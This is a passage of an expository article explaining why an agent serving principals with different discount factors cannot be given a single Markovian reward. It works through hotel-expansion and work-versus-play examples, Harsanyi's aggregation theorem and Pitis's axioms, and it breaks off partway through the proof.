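# Why an agent serving principals with different discount rates needs non-Markovian reward

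## Rewards, discounting and agents with several principals

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn to act from a numerical signal called reward. At each step the agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a reward. Its task is to maximize its total reward over time. Textbooks usually assume that reward represents one party's wishes, but many agents act for several parties, such as a couple at home, the owners of a business, or the generations that will live with a climate policy. Each person, group or objective an agent acts for is one of its principals, and an agent with several principals still has to act on a single ranking of possible plans. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, asked whether an ordinary reward can represent such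 a ranking when the principals differ in patience, so that a year's delay matters more to one than to another.

### Markov decision processes

The standard model of acting over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and a probability for each possible next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. If a past event still affects what happens next, the modeller has to include it in the state.

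*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two states. An agent runs a hotel owned by Alice and Bob. Each year that the hotel is in its old state, the agent can either carry on as before or expand. Carrying on pays each owner $3 million that year and leaves the hotel in its old state. Expanding costs each owner $1 million that year and moves the hotel into its expanded state, where it pays each owner $6 million a year forever and the agent has no more decisions to make.

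The payments are the rewards, and they are Markovian because each depends only on the current state and action. A non-Markovian reward also depends on the history, which is the sequence of states and actions so far, or just on how many steps have passed. A bonus for expanding within the first three years would be non-Markovian, because the old hotel is the same state in year two as in year five.

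### Discounting and value

An endless stream of payments can have an infinite sum, so comparing two streams takes a further rule. The usual rule multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay, so a reward r that arrives after t steps counts as γ^t · r. A higher factor means more patience. Alice's factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3, so a dollar next year is worth about 67 cents to her today and 33 cents to him. Economists often quote a discount rate ρ instead, where γ = 1/(1 + ρ), so a higher rate means less patience. Alice's rate is 50% a year and Bob's is 200%.

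The value of a state, for a given way of acting, is the expected discounted sum of all rewards from that state onward. Splitting off the first step of the sum gives the Bellman equation,

V = R + γV′,

where R is the reward for the current step and V′ is the expected value of wherever the action leads. With it the hotel takes a few lines of arithmetic. For Alice the expanded hotel satisfies V = 6 + (2/3)V, so V = 18 (in millions of dollars). Expanding now is therefore worth −1 + (2/3) · 18 = 11 to her, against 3/(1 − 2/3) = 9 for carrying on for ever. For Bob the expanded hotel is worth only 9. Expanding now gives him −1 + (1/3) · 9 = 2, and carrying on for ever gives him 4.5.

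So Alice wants to expand at once and Bob never wants to expand, although they receive identical payments in every state and differ only in patience. An owner with these payments switches from Bob's plan to Alice's when the discount factor passes 4/7 (about 0.57). More generally, Feinberg and He (2026) state in *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* that a finite MDP has only finitely many such switching points, and that the best policy stays the same between two neighbouring ones.

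### Three kinds of policy

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations* (Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most general form, a history-dependent policy, which assigns a probability to each available action for every possible history. A time-dependent policy uses only the current state and the number of steps taken. A stationary policy picks the action, or its probabilities, from the current state alone.

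The policy "carry on whenever the hotel is old" is stationary. "Carry on for two years, then expand" is time-dependent, because it prescribes different actions in the same state at different times. If the hotel also had good and bad years, "expand after the second bad year" would depend on the history, because the date and the building's present state don't determine how many bad years have passed.

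The terminology varies between researchers. In operations research, a "Markov policy" may change with time. Feinberg and He define it as a sequence of decision rules, one for each step, and *Singularly perturbed linear programs and Markov decision processes* (2016) uses "stationary" only when the rule is the same at every step. In computer science, Bahmani and colleagues call a time-dependent policy a "counting strategy". Pitis uses "non-Markovian" for a plan that takes one action at the first step and another at every later step, but an operations researcher would call that plan a Markov policy.

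### Why one reward and one discount never call for memory

In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, one Markovian reward and one discount factor below 1, some stationary policy does at least as well from every starting state as any other policy, including those that use the full history. Intuitively, the agent faces the same actions, transition probabilities, rewards and future discounting each time it reaches a given state, so an action that is optimal there on one visit is optimal on every visit.

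A proof needs little more than the Bellman equation. Let V* be a function of the state that satisfies

V*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · E V*(s′) ],

where s′ is the next state and E denotes the expected value. Exactly one such function exists. If one puts two different guesses for V* into the right-hand side, the results differ by at most γ times the largest difference between the guesses, so applying the right-hand side again and again drives every guess towards the same solution.

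Suppose the agent follows an arbitrary policy. Whatever action it takes in state s, the reward plus γ times the expected V* of the next state is at most V*(s), because V*(s) is the maximum of this quantity over all actions. Applying this inequality repeatedly over n steps shows that the expected discounted reward from those steps, plus γⁿ times the expected V* of the state the agent has reached, is at most V* of the starting state. The γⁿ term goes to zero as n grows, so no policy has an expected discounted reward greater than V*.

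A stationary policy that always takes a maximizing action satisfies each of those inequalities with equality, so it earns exactly V*. The argument works because neither R nor γ depends on time. If either did, the maximizing action in a state could change over time.

The theorem allows a time-dependent plan to tie with the best stationary policy. If the hotel's owner has a discount factor of exactly 4/7, every possible expansion date gives the same value, 7, so waiting two years is as good as any other choice. But a time-dependent plan can't beat the best stationary policy under one Markovian reward and one discount, so if such a plan is strictly better than every stationary one, the objective can't have that form.

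### Patience as a preference and patience as a setting

Researchers use the discount factor for two different purposes, one of which is technical. Bahmani and colleagues note that discounting effectively limits how far ahead the calculation has to go and supplies the shrinking property on which the proof above relies. In training, a lower factor also means that the agent need not estimate rewards in the distant future, where its estimates are noisiest. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) cites researchers who treat the factor as an adjustable parameter. Some tune it by meta-learning, in which one learning process sets the parameters of another, and others change it during training to keep training stable.

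The other purpose of discounting is to represent what somebody wants. People prefer a dollar today to a dollar next year, some more strongly than others, and a discount factor can represent how strongly. Pitis treats this kind of discounting as part of the task definition.

Only this second use produces a conflict between principals. An engineer could replace Bob's 1/3 with 2/3 without giving him grounds for complaint if 1/3 were just a setting chosen to make training run smoothly, but the same change would override Bob's actual preference about waiting if 1/3 represented that preference. In practice, one number can serve both purposes, because an agent that plans with a discount factor chosen for stability also acts with the patience that factor implies.

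### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is the conjecture that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected cumulative sum of a scalar reward, a single number received at each step. This conjecture underlies the use of reward as a general language for goals. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly what it requires of a set of preferences. If the reward may depend on the whole history, the four standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty are enough, because the reward for each step can be the amount that step adds to the utility of the history so far. A Markovian reward requires one more condition: placing the same step in front of two possible futures must scale the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor, which is then the discount for that step.

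A single person with a constant discount factor meets that condition. Whether one number can represent the goals of several people is disputed more broadly, but differences in patience alone make the extra condition harder to meet.

### One agent, two people

Pitis gives the example of a household robot that serves Alice and her husband Bob, and notes that its designer cannot assume they are equally patient. A designer who wants to count both equally could add their rewards. The robot would then receive the sum of Alice's and Bob's rewards at each step and maximize the discounted total under a single discount factor. Alternatively, the designer could add their values, by calculating what each complete plan is worth to Alice under her own discount factor and to Bob under his, then summing the two.

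When the principals share a discount factor, these methods are equivalent. Two sums with the same weights γ^t can be added term by term to give one sum of combined rewards, which is why Bahmani and colleagues treat principals with equal factors as a single principal. When the factors differ, the methods give different results, and the hotel example shows by how much. The table gives the value of each plan to the two owners, in millions of dollars.

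| Plan | Alice (factor 2/3) | Bob (factor 1/3) | Sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand at once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| Wait one year, then expand | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| Wait two years, then expand | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| Wait three years, then expand | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never expand | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Waiting two years to expand the hotel gives the highest sum of Alice's and Bob's values. Bob gains more from the delay than Alice loses until the third year, when Alice loses more than Bob gains. Randomizing does not help, since any policy for this hotel amounts to a lottery over expansion dates, and the expected sum from a lottery cannot exceed the sum from its best date.

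Adding the rewards never makes this plan the only optimum. The combined payments are double the old ones: 6 for carrying on, −2 for expanding and 12 a year afterwards. The agent expands at once if its single discount factor is above 4/7 and never expands if it is below. Other Markovian rewards also fail, because waiting two years strictly beats every stationary policy, and by the theorem above no Markovian reward with one discount factor can have such a plan as its only optimum.

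Writing out the sum of values shows where the trouble lies. With Alice's factor taken outside, the total is the sum over years t of

(2/3)^t · [ Alice's reward + (1/2)^t · Bob's reward ].

The bracket is the reward the agent would have to receive in year t, and it depends on the date. A year of running the old hotel counts as 6 at the start, 4.5 a year later and 3.75 the year after that. The condition that Bowling and colleagues identified fails for the same reason. A year's delay shrinks any difference between two plans to two thirds of its size for Alice and to one third for Bob, so the combined difference doesn't shrink by a fixed factor. How much it shrinks depends on whose interests are at stake.

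All this rests on one example and one way of combining two people's interests, an equally weighted sum. Pitis proved more generally that when principals discount the future at different rates, no reward that depends only on the current state and action, paired with a single discount rate, can express a combined preference that respects their shared indifferences and stays consistent over time.

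## A worked example: one agent, a work objective and a play objective

Pitis illustrates the problem with an example he calls the Procrastinator's Peril, which has one state and two actions. Each day an agent either works or plays, and its choice doesn't change what it can do the next day. Its two principals are a work objective and a play objective. A day of play gives the play objective a reward of 0.5, and a day of work gives the work objective a reward of 0.3. The discount factor is 0.5 for the play objective and 0.9 for the work objective. Neither objective gets any reward from the other activity.

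Here the agent can switch between work and play as often as it likes, but the difficulty from the hotel example remains. Expanding the hotel was permanent, so this example shows that the difficulty doesn't depend on having to time an irreversible step.

### What each plan is worth

Playing for ever gives the play objective 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …, which adds up to 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1. Working for ever gives the work objective 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3. If the agent plays for the first n days and works from then on, the play objective gets 1 − 0.5ⁿ and the work objective gets 3 · 0.9ⁿ. The table adds the two values with equal weight.

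| Plan | Play objective | Work objective | Sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 0.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

Playing once and then working is the best of these four plans and of all possible plans. Since the state never changes, the agent can choose each day's action separately. Seen from the first day, playing after a delay of t days adds 0.5 · 0.5^t to the sum, and working adds 0.3 · 0.9^t. Play adds more on the first day (0.5 against 0.3), but work adds more on the second (0.27 against 0.25) and third (0.243 against 0.125). Each further day halves the figure for play and reduces the figure for work by only a tenth, so work continues to add more. Tossing a coin to choose a day's action would yield an average of that day's two figures, which can't exceed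 the larger one.

The same plan is best for any daily play reward between 0.3 and 0.54, so the example doesn't depend on a precise choice of numbers. Above that range the agent should play longer before working, and below it the agent should work from the start. One day of play followed by 30 days of work already yields 3.09, more than working forever.

### An agent that plans afresh each day

Suppose the agent follows the best plan and plays on the first day, then recalculates the plan on the second morning, still giving the two objectives equal weight. Its state, actions and rewards are the same as before, so the best plan is again to play today and work from tomorrow. If the agent recalculates every morning, it will keep putting off work until the next day and never start.

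The two evaluations of the second day conflict. On the first day, the plan to work on the second day beats the plan to play by 0.02, because a day's delay reduces play's 0.5 to 0.25 but work's 0.3 only to 0.27. On the second day, that delay is gone and play is ahead by 0.20. Each objective discounts at a constant rate, so it ranks any two plans the same way at any time, and the reversal arises only when the two objectives are added together.

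The resulting plan is worth 1.00, the lowest value in the table and less than a third of what the agent could have had. A few plans are even worse, such as working only on the first day and playing ever after, which yields 0.80. The later days do not gain what the first day loses. On every morning, by that morning's own equally weighted sum, the future that the agent will actually bring about is worth 1.00, while working forever would be worth 3.00.

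Economists found the same reversal among people. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) describes a household of two, Constantine with a discount factor of 0.5 and Patience with 0.8, who enjoy whatever the household consumes equally. They can have 10 units of enjoyment each today or 15 each tomorrow. Taking the 10 today gives a total of 20 and waiting gives 15 · (0.8 + 0.5) = 19.5, so they take the 10 today. If both options come a day later, the totals become 13 and 13.35, so they prefer to wait.

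A unit of enjoyment for both members counts as 2 today, 1.3 tomorrow and 0.89 the day after. The household's joint discount factor is therefore 0.65 for the first day of delay and about 0.68 for the second, and it rises towards Patience's 0.8 for longer delays. Waiting a day to turn 10 into 15 is worthwhile when the factor exceeds 2/3, so the household won't wait from today to tomorrow but plans to wait from tomorrow to the day after, even though neither member's own discount factor changes with the delay.

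Jackson and Yariv also ran laboratory experiments in which one subject chose payment streams for others with different discount factors. Three quarters of these planners favoured the present in this way, and fewer than two percent were consistent over time. Just under a third chose as if they were only adding up everyone's payoffs, while the rest also seemed to give weight to equality, so the pattern isn't limited to planners who only add up payoffs.

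Procrastination in a single person may have a similar source, if we think of the person as a bundle of motives with different time horizons. Pitis, Bailey and Ba connected the argument to irrational procrastination in humans in an earlier workshop version of Pitis's paper, *Rational Multi-Objective Agents Must Admit Non-Markov Reward Representations*.

### Would foresight help?

The agent above wrongly expects that it will work tomorrow. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), call people "naive" if they assume their future selves will share today's preferences, and "sophisticated" if they know how those preferences will change. In their model, a person must do a task exactly once. Sophisticated people are less prone to put off an unpleasant task because they foresee how long the delay would last.

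Foresight makes no difference in the work-and-play example. Today's action doesn't affect tomorrow's options, so an agent that correctly expects to play tomorrow still compares 0.5 with 0.3 today and plays again. Foresight would help only if the agent could bind itself in advance, or if its later choices depended on its earlier actions, which would require memory.

The hotel agent has the same problem if it recalculates the sum of Alice's and Bob's values each year. The owners' combined value is lower if the hotel expands now than if it expands after any delay or never expands. The agent therefore waits every year, whatever it expects to do later, and the hotel never expands. This loses little value in the hotel example (13.50 instead of 14.11), but the same method loses more than two thirds of the value in the work-and-play example.

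### What a Markovian reward can favour

Replacing the two objectives with a single Markovian reward does not cure the procrastination, because no such reward makes playing once and then working the only best plan. With a single state, a Markovian reward consists of two numbers, one for a day of play and one for a day of work. Whatever the discount factor, the only best plan is to play for ever if the number for play is higher, and to work for ever if the number for work is higher. If the numbers are equal, all plans tie, and the agent has no more reason to play once and then work than to play for ever.

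In the table, playing once and then working forever has a value of 3.20, compared with 3.00 for always working. The two plans differ only on the first day, so a Markovian reward can reproduce this ranking only if it is higher for play than for work. But always working also has a higher value than always playing, 3.00 to 1.00, which requires a higher reward for work. No Markovian reward can meet both requirements, and the general theorem extends this kind of conflict far beyond one state and one choice of weights.

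The most obvious reward is the sum of the two original ones, which gives 0.5 for play and 0.3 for work. Under any single discount factor, this reward leads the agent to play forever, because a constant 0.5 is worth more than a constant 0.3. Adding rewards therefore gets even this simple comparison wrong, since adding values puts playing forever far below working forever. The summed reward ignores the fact that an endless stream of equal daily rewards is worth ten times the daily amount to the work objective and only twice the daily amount to the play objective. Pitis notes that earlier research on merging several decision processes into one assumed equal discount factors.

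The designer could multiply play's reward by a weight before adding it to work's reward. At a weight of 0.6, a day of play counts as 0.3, the same as a day of work. The agent plays forever at any higher weight and works forever at any lower one, so no weight makes it play for only one day.

A weight of 0.2 corrects for the fact that a lasting stream of reward is worth twice the daily amount under one objective and ten times under the other. The weighted reward is then 0.1 for play and 0.3 for work, and with a discount factor of 0.9 it gives both constant plans their correct values. The next table compares it with the plain sum of rewards, also with a factor of 0.9.

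| Plan | Sum of values | Sum of rewards | Sum with play's reward × 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 3.20 | 3.20 | 2.80 |
| Play twice, then work | 3.18 | 3.38 | 2.62 |

The corrected reward goes wrong only on plans that change with time, where it puts the best plan below working for ever. It is right about random stationary policies too. If the agent plays with probability q every day, the play objective expects q and the work objective expects 3(1 − q), for a total of

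q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q,

and the corrected reward gives the same total. A designer who compared policies of this kind only, as one easily might with an agent that can follow no others, would find no error in the reward at all.

The total in the formula falls steadily as q rises, so a memoryless agent does best with q = 0. This earns 3.00, the most that any stationary policy can earn, including one that chooses at random.

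Randomizing does help a memoryless agent in the hotel example, where Bahmani and colleagues describe a random stationary policy worth 13.67, more than either fixed choice. The policy expands with probability 1/4 in each year that the hotel is old. (Their text gives 1/4 as the probability of carrying on, but 13.67 is the value when 1/4 is the probability of expanding.) Randomizing acts as a crude timer because it makes a delay of a few years likely, and after expanding the agent has no choice left to make. In the work-and-play example, the agent chooses again every day. A memoryless agent that plays with some probability on the first day plays with the same probability on the hundredth, when work matters far more to the sum.

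### What the best plan has to know

The agent falls 0.20 short because it has no memory, and better tuning can't close the gap. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* shows that when an agent maximizes a sum of rewards with different discount factors, there may be no stationary policy, random or otherwise, that comes arbitrarily close to the best achievable value, even with finitely many states and actions. In such finite problems, however, there is always an optimal time-dependent policy that becomes stationary after a certain date. In this example, that date is the second day, and the agent works from then on.

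Knowing the date is enough in general. Feinberg and Shwartz show in *Mixed Criteria* that adding the step number to the state turns a problem with several discount factors into a standard problem with a single factor. Changing weights resolve the work-and-play example in this way. The enlarged states are "day one", "day two" and so on, and the reward for play can shrink from one day to the next.

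Instead of a calendar, the agent could record only whether it has ever played. It would follow the best plan by playing if it hasn't and working if it has. An ordinary reward would then also suffice: 0.5 for the first day of play, nothing for any later day of play and 0.3 for each day of work, with a discount factor of 0.9. Under this reward, playing on the first day and then working earns 3.20, while delaying the one day of play to the second day earns 3.18. The reward is still non-Markovian with respect to the original single state, because it depends on whether the agent has played before.

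The two kinds of memory lead to different choices if the agent departs from its plan. Suppose it works on the first day by accident. An agent that tracks the date works on the second day too and ends with 3.00. An agent that tracks what it has done plays on the second day, because it has not yet played, and ends with 2.98 by the original sum of values. The difference is small, but it shows that the sum favors play only on the first day and does not favor making up a missed day of play later.

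## The requirements placed on the combined preference

Both examples added the principals' values with equal weight, so some other way of combining them might still be compatible with an ordinary reward. To cover every reasonable method at once, Pitis starts from four axioms that any acceptable aggregate preference should satisfy. The first two apply to each principal's own preference as well as to the aggregate, and the last two link the aggregate to the principals.

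### What the agent ranks

The axioms concern prospects. A prospect, written (s, Π), is the random future of starting in state s and following policy Π. The lottery αp + (1 − α)q gives prospect p with probability α and prospect q otherwise. The symbol ≻ means strict preference, and ≈ means indifference.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, considered and rejected two simpler things to rank. A completed sequence of states and actions is ambiguous when the agent took a risk that did no harm, because one could judge either what happened or what could have happened. With policies alone, which of two is better may depend on the starting state.

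A prospect includes neither the date nor the past. Ranking prospects therefore assumes time invariance, meaning that the same ranking rule applies at every date, whatever happened earlier. The 2019 paper calls this "Markov preference" and treats it as an assumption separate from the axioms.

### Choice under risk

Axiom 1 consists of four conditions on rational choice, usually called the VNM axioms after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The table lists each condition and uses the hotel example to show an agent that breaks it.

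| Condition | Definition | An agent that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | If p ≻ q, then not q ≻ p | Prefers expanding now to waiting, and also waiting to expanding now |
| Negative transitivity | If neither p ≻ q nor q ≻ r, then not p ≻ r | Ignores gaps below $0.6 million, so it has no preference between 14.0 and 13.5 or between 13.5 and 13.0, but prefers 14.0 to 13.0 |
| Independence | If p ≻ q and 0 < α ≤ 1, then αp + (1 − α)r ≻ αq + (1 − α)r | Prefers waiting a year to expanding now, but reverses this when a coin toss may cancel whichever plan it picks |
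| Continuity | If p ≻ q ≻ r, then some lottery between p and r is better than q, and another is worse than q | Refuses any gain that brings a risk of fire, however small the risk |

A ranking meets these conditions exactly when there is a numerical value V such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected V. The zero and unit of V are arbitrary, since aV + b gives the same ranking for any positive a, but no other rescaling preserves the expected-value form.

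Preferences between gambles determine the relative distances on this scale. Expanding at once is worth 11 to Alice, waiting one year is worth 10.33, and never expanding is worth 9. Since 10.33 is two thirds of the way from 9 to 11, she is indifferent between waiting a year for certain and a lottery with a 2/3 chance of expanding at once and a 1/3 chance of never expanding.

### Dynamic consistency and the discount it implies

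Let aΠ be the plan of taking action a now and following Π afterwards, and let T(s, a) be the probability distribution over the next state. Axiom 2, dynamic consistency, is the condition that

(s, aΠ) ≻ (s, aΩ) if and only if (T(s, a), Π) ≻ (T(s, a), Ω).

The left side is today's comparison of two plans for tomorrow, and the right side is the comparison of the same plans once the agent has acted. An agent that recalculates every morning breaks the axiom, because on the first day it prefers to work on the second day, but on the second day it prefers to play.

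In the 2019 paper, Pitis derived a general form of the Bellman equation from the first two axioms. Fix a state s and an action a, and let only the later policy Π vary. One can score each Π by V(s, aΠ), its value as seen before the action, or by V(T(s, a), Π), its value as seen after it. Dynamic consistency makes the two scores rank every policy and every lottery over policies identically. Both are expected-value scores for the same ranking, so they can differ only in zero and unit. Hence there are a number R(s, a) and a positive number γ(s, a) for which

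V(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + γ(s, a) · V(T(s, a), Π).

The reward shifts the zero of the utility scale, and the discount changes its unit. For the aggregate preference, the discount is γ_Σ.

The derivation allows γ to vary with the state and action. Pitis gives the example of an agent that walks along a cliff on a high, middle or low path and can jump down a level but never climb. Staying on the high path forever is worth 50, and staying on the middle path forever is worth 0. Starting the descent from the high path is worth 70 if the agent does so immediately and 60 if it takes one more step first. From the middle path, the corresponding values are 80 and 70.

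With a fixed discount factor γ, each step along the high path would need a reward of 60 − 70γ, and each step along the middle path 70 − 80γ. The middle path's reward is larger by 10(1 − γ), so staying there for ever would have to be better than staying on the high path, which contradicts the stated values. Letting the discount factor differ between the paths removes the contradiction. For example, the high path can have a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5, and the middle path a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875. The factor can even exceed 1 on some steps if discounting prevails in the long run. Pitis allows all these variable discounts in the impossibility result, so it is not limited to the ordinary case of a constant factor.

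### Pareto indifference

Axiom 3 requires that if p ≈ q for every principal, then p ≈ q for the aggregate. The agent therefore may not introduce preferences that none of its principals share.

This rules out a preference between the following two lotteries over the hotel's expansion date. One expands at once with probability 2/11 and otherwise after two years. The other never expands with probability 2/11 and otherwise expands after one year. Each is worth 10.09 to Alice and 3.82 to Bob, so neither owner minds which one the agent picks.

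Suppose a designer has the agent maximize the owners' combined payments with a discount factor of 1/2, midway between theirs. The agent values the lottery that always expands at 11.23 and the other at 11.18, so it prefers the first even though the owners are indifferent. The gap is wide enough that if the second lottery came with an immediate $10,000 for each owner, both would prefer it and the agent would still choose the first.

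The usual Pareto principle is stronger than Pareto indifference. It requires the aggregate to rank p at least as high as q whenever every principal does, and strictly higher if some principal also strictly prefers p. Pareto indifference follows, since principals who are all indifferent rank each prospect at least as high as the other. The converse fails, because an agent that always did the opposite of what its only principal wanted would satisfy Pareto indifference but violate the Pareto principle.

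Pitis chose the weaker axiom to allow for deviant principals, so that the aggregate may go against a sociopath's wishes when everyone else is indifferent. The weaker axiom also makes the impossibility result more general, because anyone who accepts the usual principle must also accept the weaker one.

### Why the aggregate must be a weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that Axioms 1 and 3 determine the form of the aggregate value. If every principal and the aggregate satisfy the VNM axioms, and the aggregate respects Pareto indifference, then

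V_Σ(p) = c + w₁V₁(p) + w₂V₂(p) + …,

with a constant c and one aggregation weight w for each principal. The weights are the same in every state and for every policy.

Suppose there are two principals, Alice and Bob. Each prospect has a pair of values, one for Alice and one for Bob. If two prospects have the same pair, Alice and Bob are both indifferent between them, so the aggregate preference must be too. The aggregate value can therefore depend only on the pair. Alice's, Bob's and the aggregate values are all expected values, so each value of a fair coin toss between two prospects is the midpoint of the corresponding values of those prospects. The aggregate value of the midpoint between any two pairs is thus the midpoint of their aggregate values, and uneven odds give the corresponding weighted averages. Only a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's values, plus a constant, has this property.

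In the hotel, the theorem turns one judgment into others. Since the aggregate must be indifferent between the two lotteries above, its values satisfy

2 · V(expand at once) + 9 · V(wait two years) = 2 · V(never expand) + 9 · V(wait one year).

An agent that is indifferent between expanding at once and never expanding must then also be indifferent between waiting one year and waiting two. Compared with expanding at once, Alice loses 2 and Bob gains 2.5 if the agent never expands, so the first indifference implies that the agent gives Alice 1.25 times Bob's weight.

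*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that needs almost no mathematics. Ann and Bob each have a fruit they like, and both like coconuts least. In one lottery, a fair coin decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get a coconut. In the other, it decides which of them gets the fruit they like and which gets a coconut. Each person's chances are the same in both lotteries, so the two are equally good overall. The values must therefore add, meaning that the gain from pleasing both people equals the gain from pleasing Ann alone plus the gain from pleasing Bob alone.

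This proof assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur with any outcome for Bob. The assumption fails for the hotel, because its owners always receive the same payments. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi's original proof relied on the same assumption without stating it. The theorem holds without this assumption, though more than one set of weights may then represent the same ranking.

Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights. It also allows a weight of zero, which the last axiom is meant to exclude.

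### Two technical conditions

Axiom 4 has two parts, unrestricted domain and sensitivity. Unrestricted domain means that the aggregation method must produce an aggregate preference for every possible set of principals' preferences that satisfy the first two axioms. A method that worked only for principals with equal discount factors would violate it. Sensitivity means that, for each principal, some change in that principal's preferences must change the aggregate when the others' preferences are held fixed.

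The sensitivity requirement rules out an agent that maximizes Alice's value and ignores Bob's. Such an agent would satisfy every other requirement, and it would need only Alice's Markovian reward and her discount factor.

Ignoring a principal is not always so obvious. In the work-and-play example, multiplying play's reward by 0.2 and using a discount factor of 0.9 seemed to count both objectives. But every day without work is a day of play, so rewarding play at that factor amounts to penalizing work with the work objective's own patience. The value of any plan comes out as

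1 + (2/3) · (value to the work objective),

and the play objective's value has no influence at all. The plain sum of rewards with the same factor comes out as 5 minus the same term, so that agent works directly against the work objective.

Pitis takes sensitivity to imply that no weight in Harsanyi's formula is zero, but the axiom as worded is slightly too weak to imply this. For example, an agent could add Alice's and Bob's values when their discount factors match and follow Alice alone when they differ. Some changes in Bob's preferences would still alter the agent's ranking, so it satisfies sensitivity as worded, along with the other axioms. This is possible because Harsanyi's theorem covers only one fixed set of preferences at a time. Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, calls it a single-profile result for this reason, and Mongin (1994),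 in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, proved a multi-profile counterpart. The impossibility result needs the stronger condition that every weight is nonzero for the preferences the principals actually have.

### Objections to the axioms

Harsanyi used his theorem to defend utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Most criticism of the theorem concerns that use, and only some of it applies to an argument about reward.

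Critics have objected to independence on grounds of fairness. In an example from the economist Peter Diamond, two people have equal claims to something that only one can have. Giving it to either seems equally good, but tossing a coin seems better than giving it directly to one of them. A ranking by expected value must rate the toss exactly as good as either outcome. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that critics have particularly questioned the expected-utility axioms as conditions on an overall ranking, whatever their merits for one person's choices. Harsanyi (1978), in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, defended the principles he needed, including a close relative of independence, as "absolutely compelling rationality requirements for serious policy decisions".

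Giving up independence would not make a Markovian reward sufficient. Pitis showed in 2019 that the value function of every ordinary MDP satisfies the VNM axioms and dynamic consistency, so an ordinary reward cannot express an aggregate preference that violates the axioms or is dynamically inconsistent. In Diamond's case, the agent also needs memory, because an agent that prefers tossing the coin will want to toss again after it lands unless it takes into account that it has already tossed. Doubting that real people obey the axioms does not help either, as long as each principal is represented by a Markovian reward and a discount factor.

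Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection. A weighted sum of utilities is not automatically utilitarian, because the utilities in Harsanyi's sum describe choices between gambles and need not measure how well off anybody is. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with utility equal to the square root of well-being. Two people with five units of well-being each then have a total utility of 4.47, while two people with ten and zero have 3.16, although total well-being is the same.

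Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory supplied one, so the dispute is about the meaning of a word. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) defend the theorem's relevance to utilitarianism more formally. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, conceded that he and Sen had overlooked a feature of expected utility theory, but the defence built on it did not persuade him. This debate does not affect the impossibility result, which uses only the additive form and does not assume that the sum measures welfare. It does matter to a designer choosing the weights, because equal weights express equal concern for Alice and Bob only if their values are on a common scale, and the axioms do not supply one.

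Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2016), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, explain that the theorem holds when the odds are given, as in roulette, but extends badly to cases where people form their own estimates, as in a horse race. Pitis suggests applying one set of probabilities, such as the agent's own, to all the principals' preferences. The impossibility then still holds. Principals who already agree about the odds, as Alice and Bob do, face it even without this step.

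The objections that would weaken the result are to Axioms 3 and 4. Unrestricted domain would lose its appeal if there were one correct rate for everyone to discount the future. The agent could then apply that rate to all its principals, and there would be no conflict. Pitis mentions this possibility and leaves it open. People who value equality in itself may doubt Pareto indifference. They may prefer the lottery that pleases either both Ann and Bob or neither to the one that is certain to leave them unequal, even though each person's chances are the same in both. Without this axiom, the split-the-difference agent from the hotel would satisfy the other requirements. But it would not give these people what they want, because an agent that aims at equal totals generally has to know how much each principal has already received, so its reward would also depend on the past.

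## The proof that no Markovian reward can do it

Pitis's Theorem 4 applies wherever an agent has at least three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two. It states that if principals may have different discount factors, no method of aggregation satisfies all four axioms for every set of principals. A Markovian reward with a discount always satisfies the first two axioms, so no such reward can represent an aggregate that satisfies the other two in every case. In the 2022 workshop version, Pitis and colleagues had already derived an impossibility result from axioms that included the VNM conditions, Pareto indifference and dynamic consistency.

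The proof calculates one number in two ways and finds that the answers agree only if the discount factors do.

### One difference, calculated twice

Suppose an agent with two principals takes action a in state s and then follows either Π or Ω. The reward for a is the same either way, so it cancels when we compare the two plans. Let D₁ be the amount by which principal 1 values Π above Ω once the agent has acted:

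D₁ = V₁(T(s, a), Π) − V₁(T(s, a), Ω).

D₂ is the same difference for principal 2. By each principal's Bellman equation, the differences before the action are γ₁D₁ and γ₂D₂.

The number to calculate is the aggregate's difference before the action. By Harsanyi's theorem it is a weighted sum of the principals' differences before the action, and the constant c cancels:

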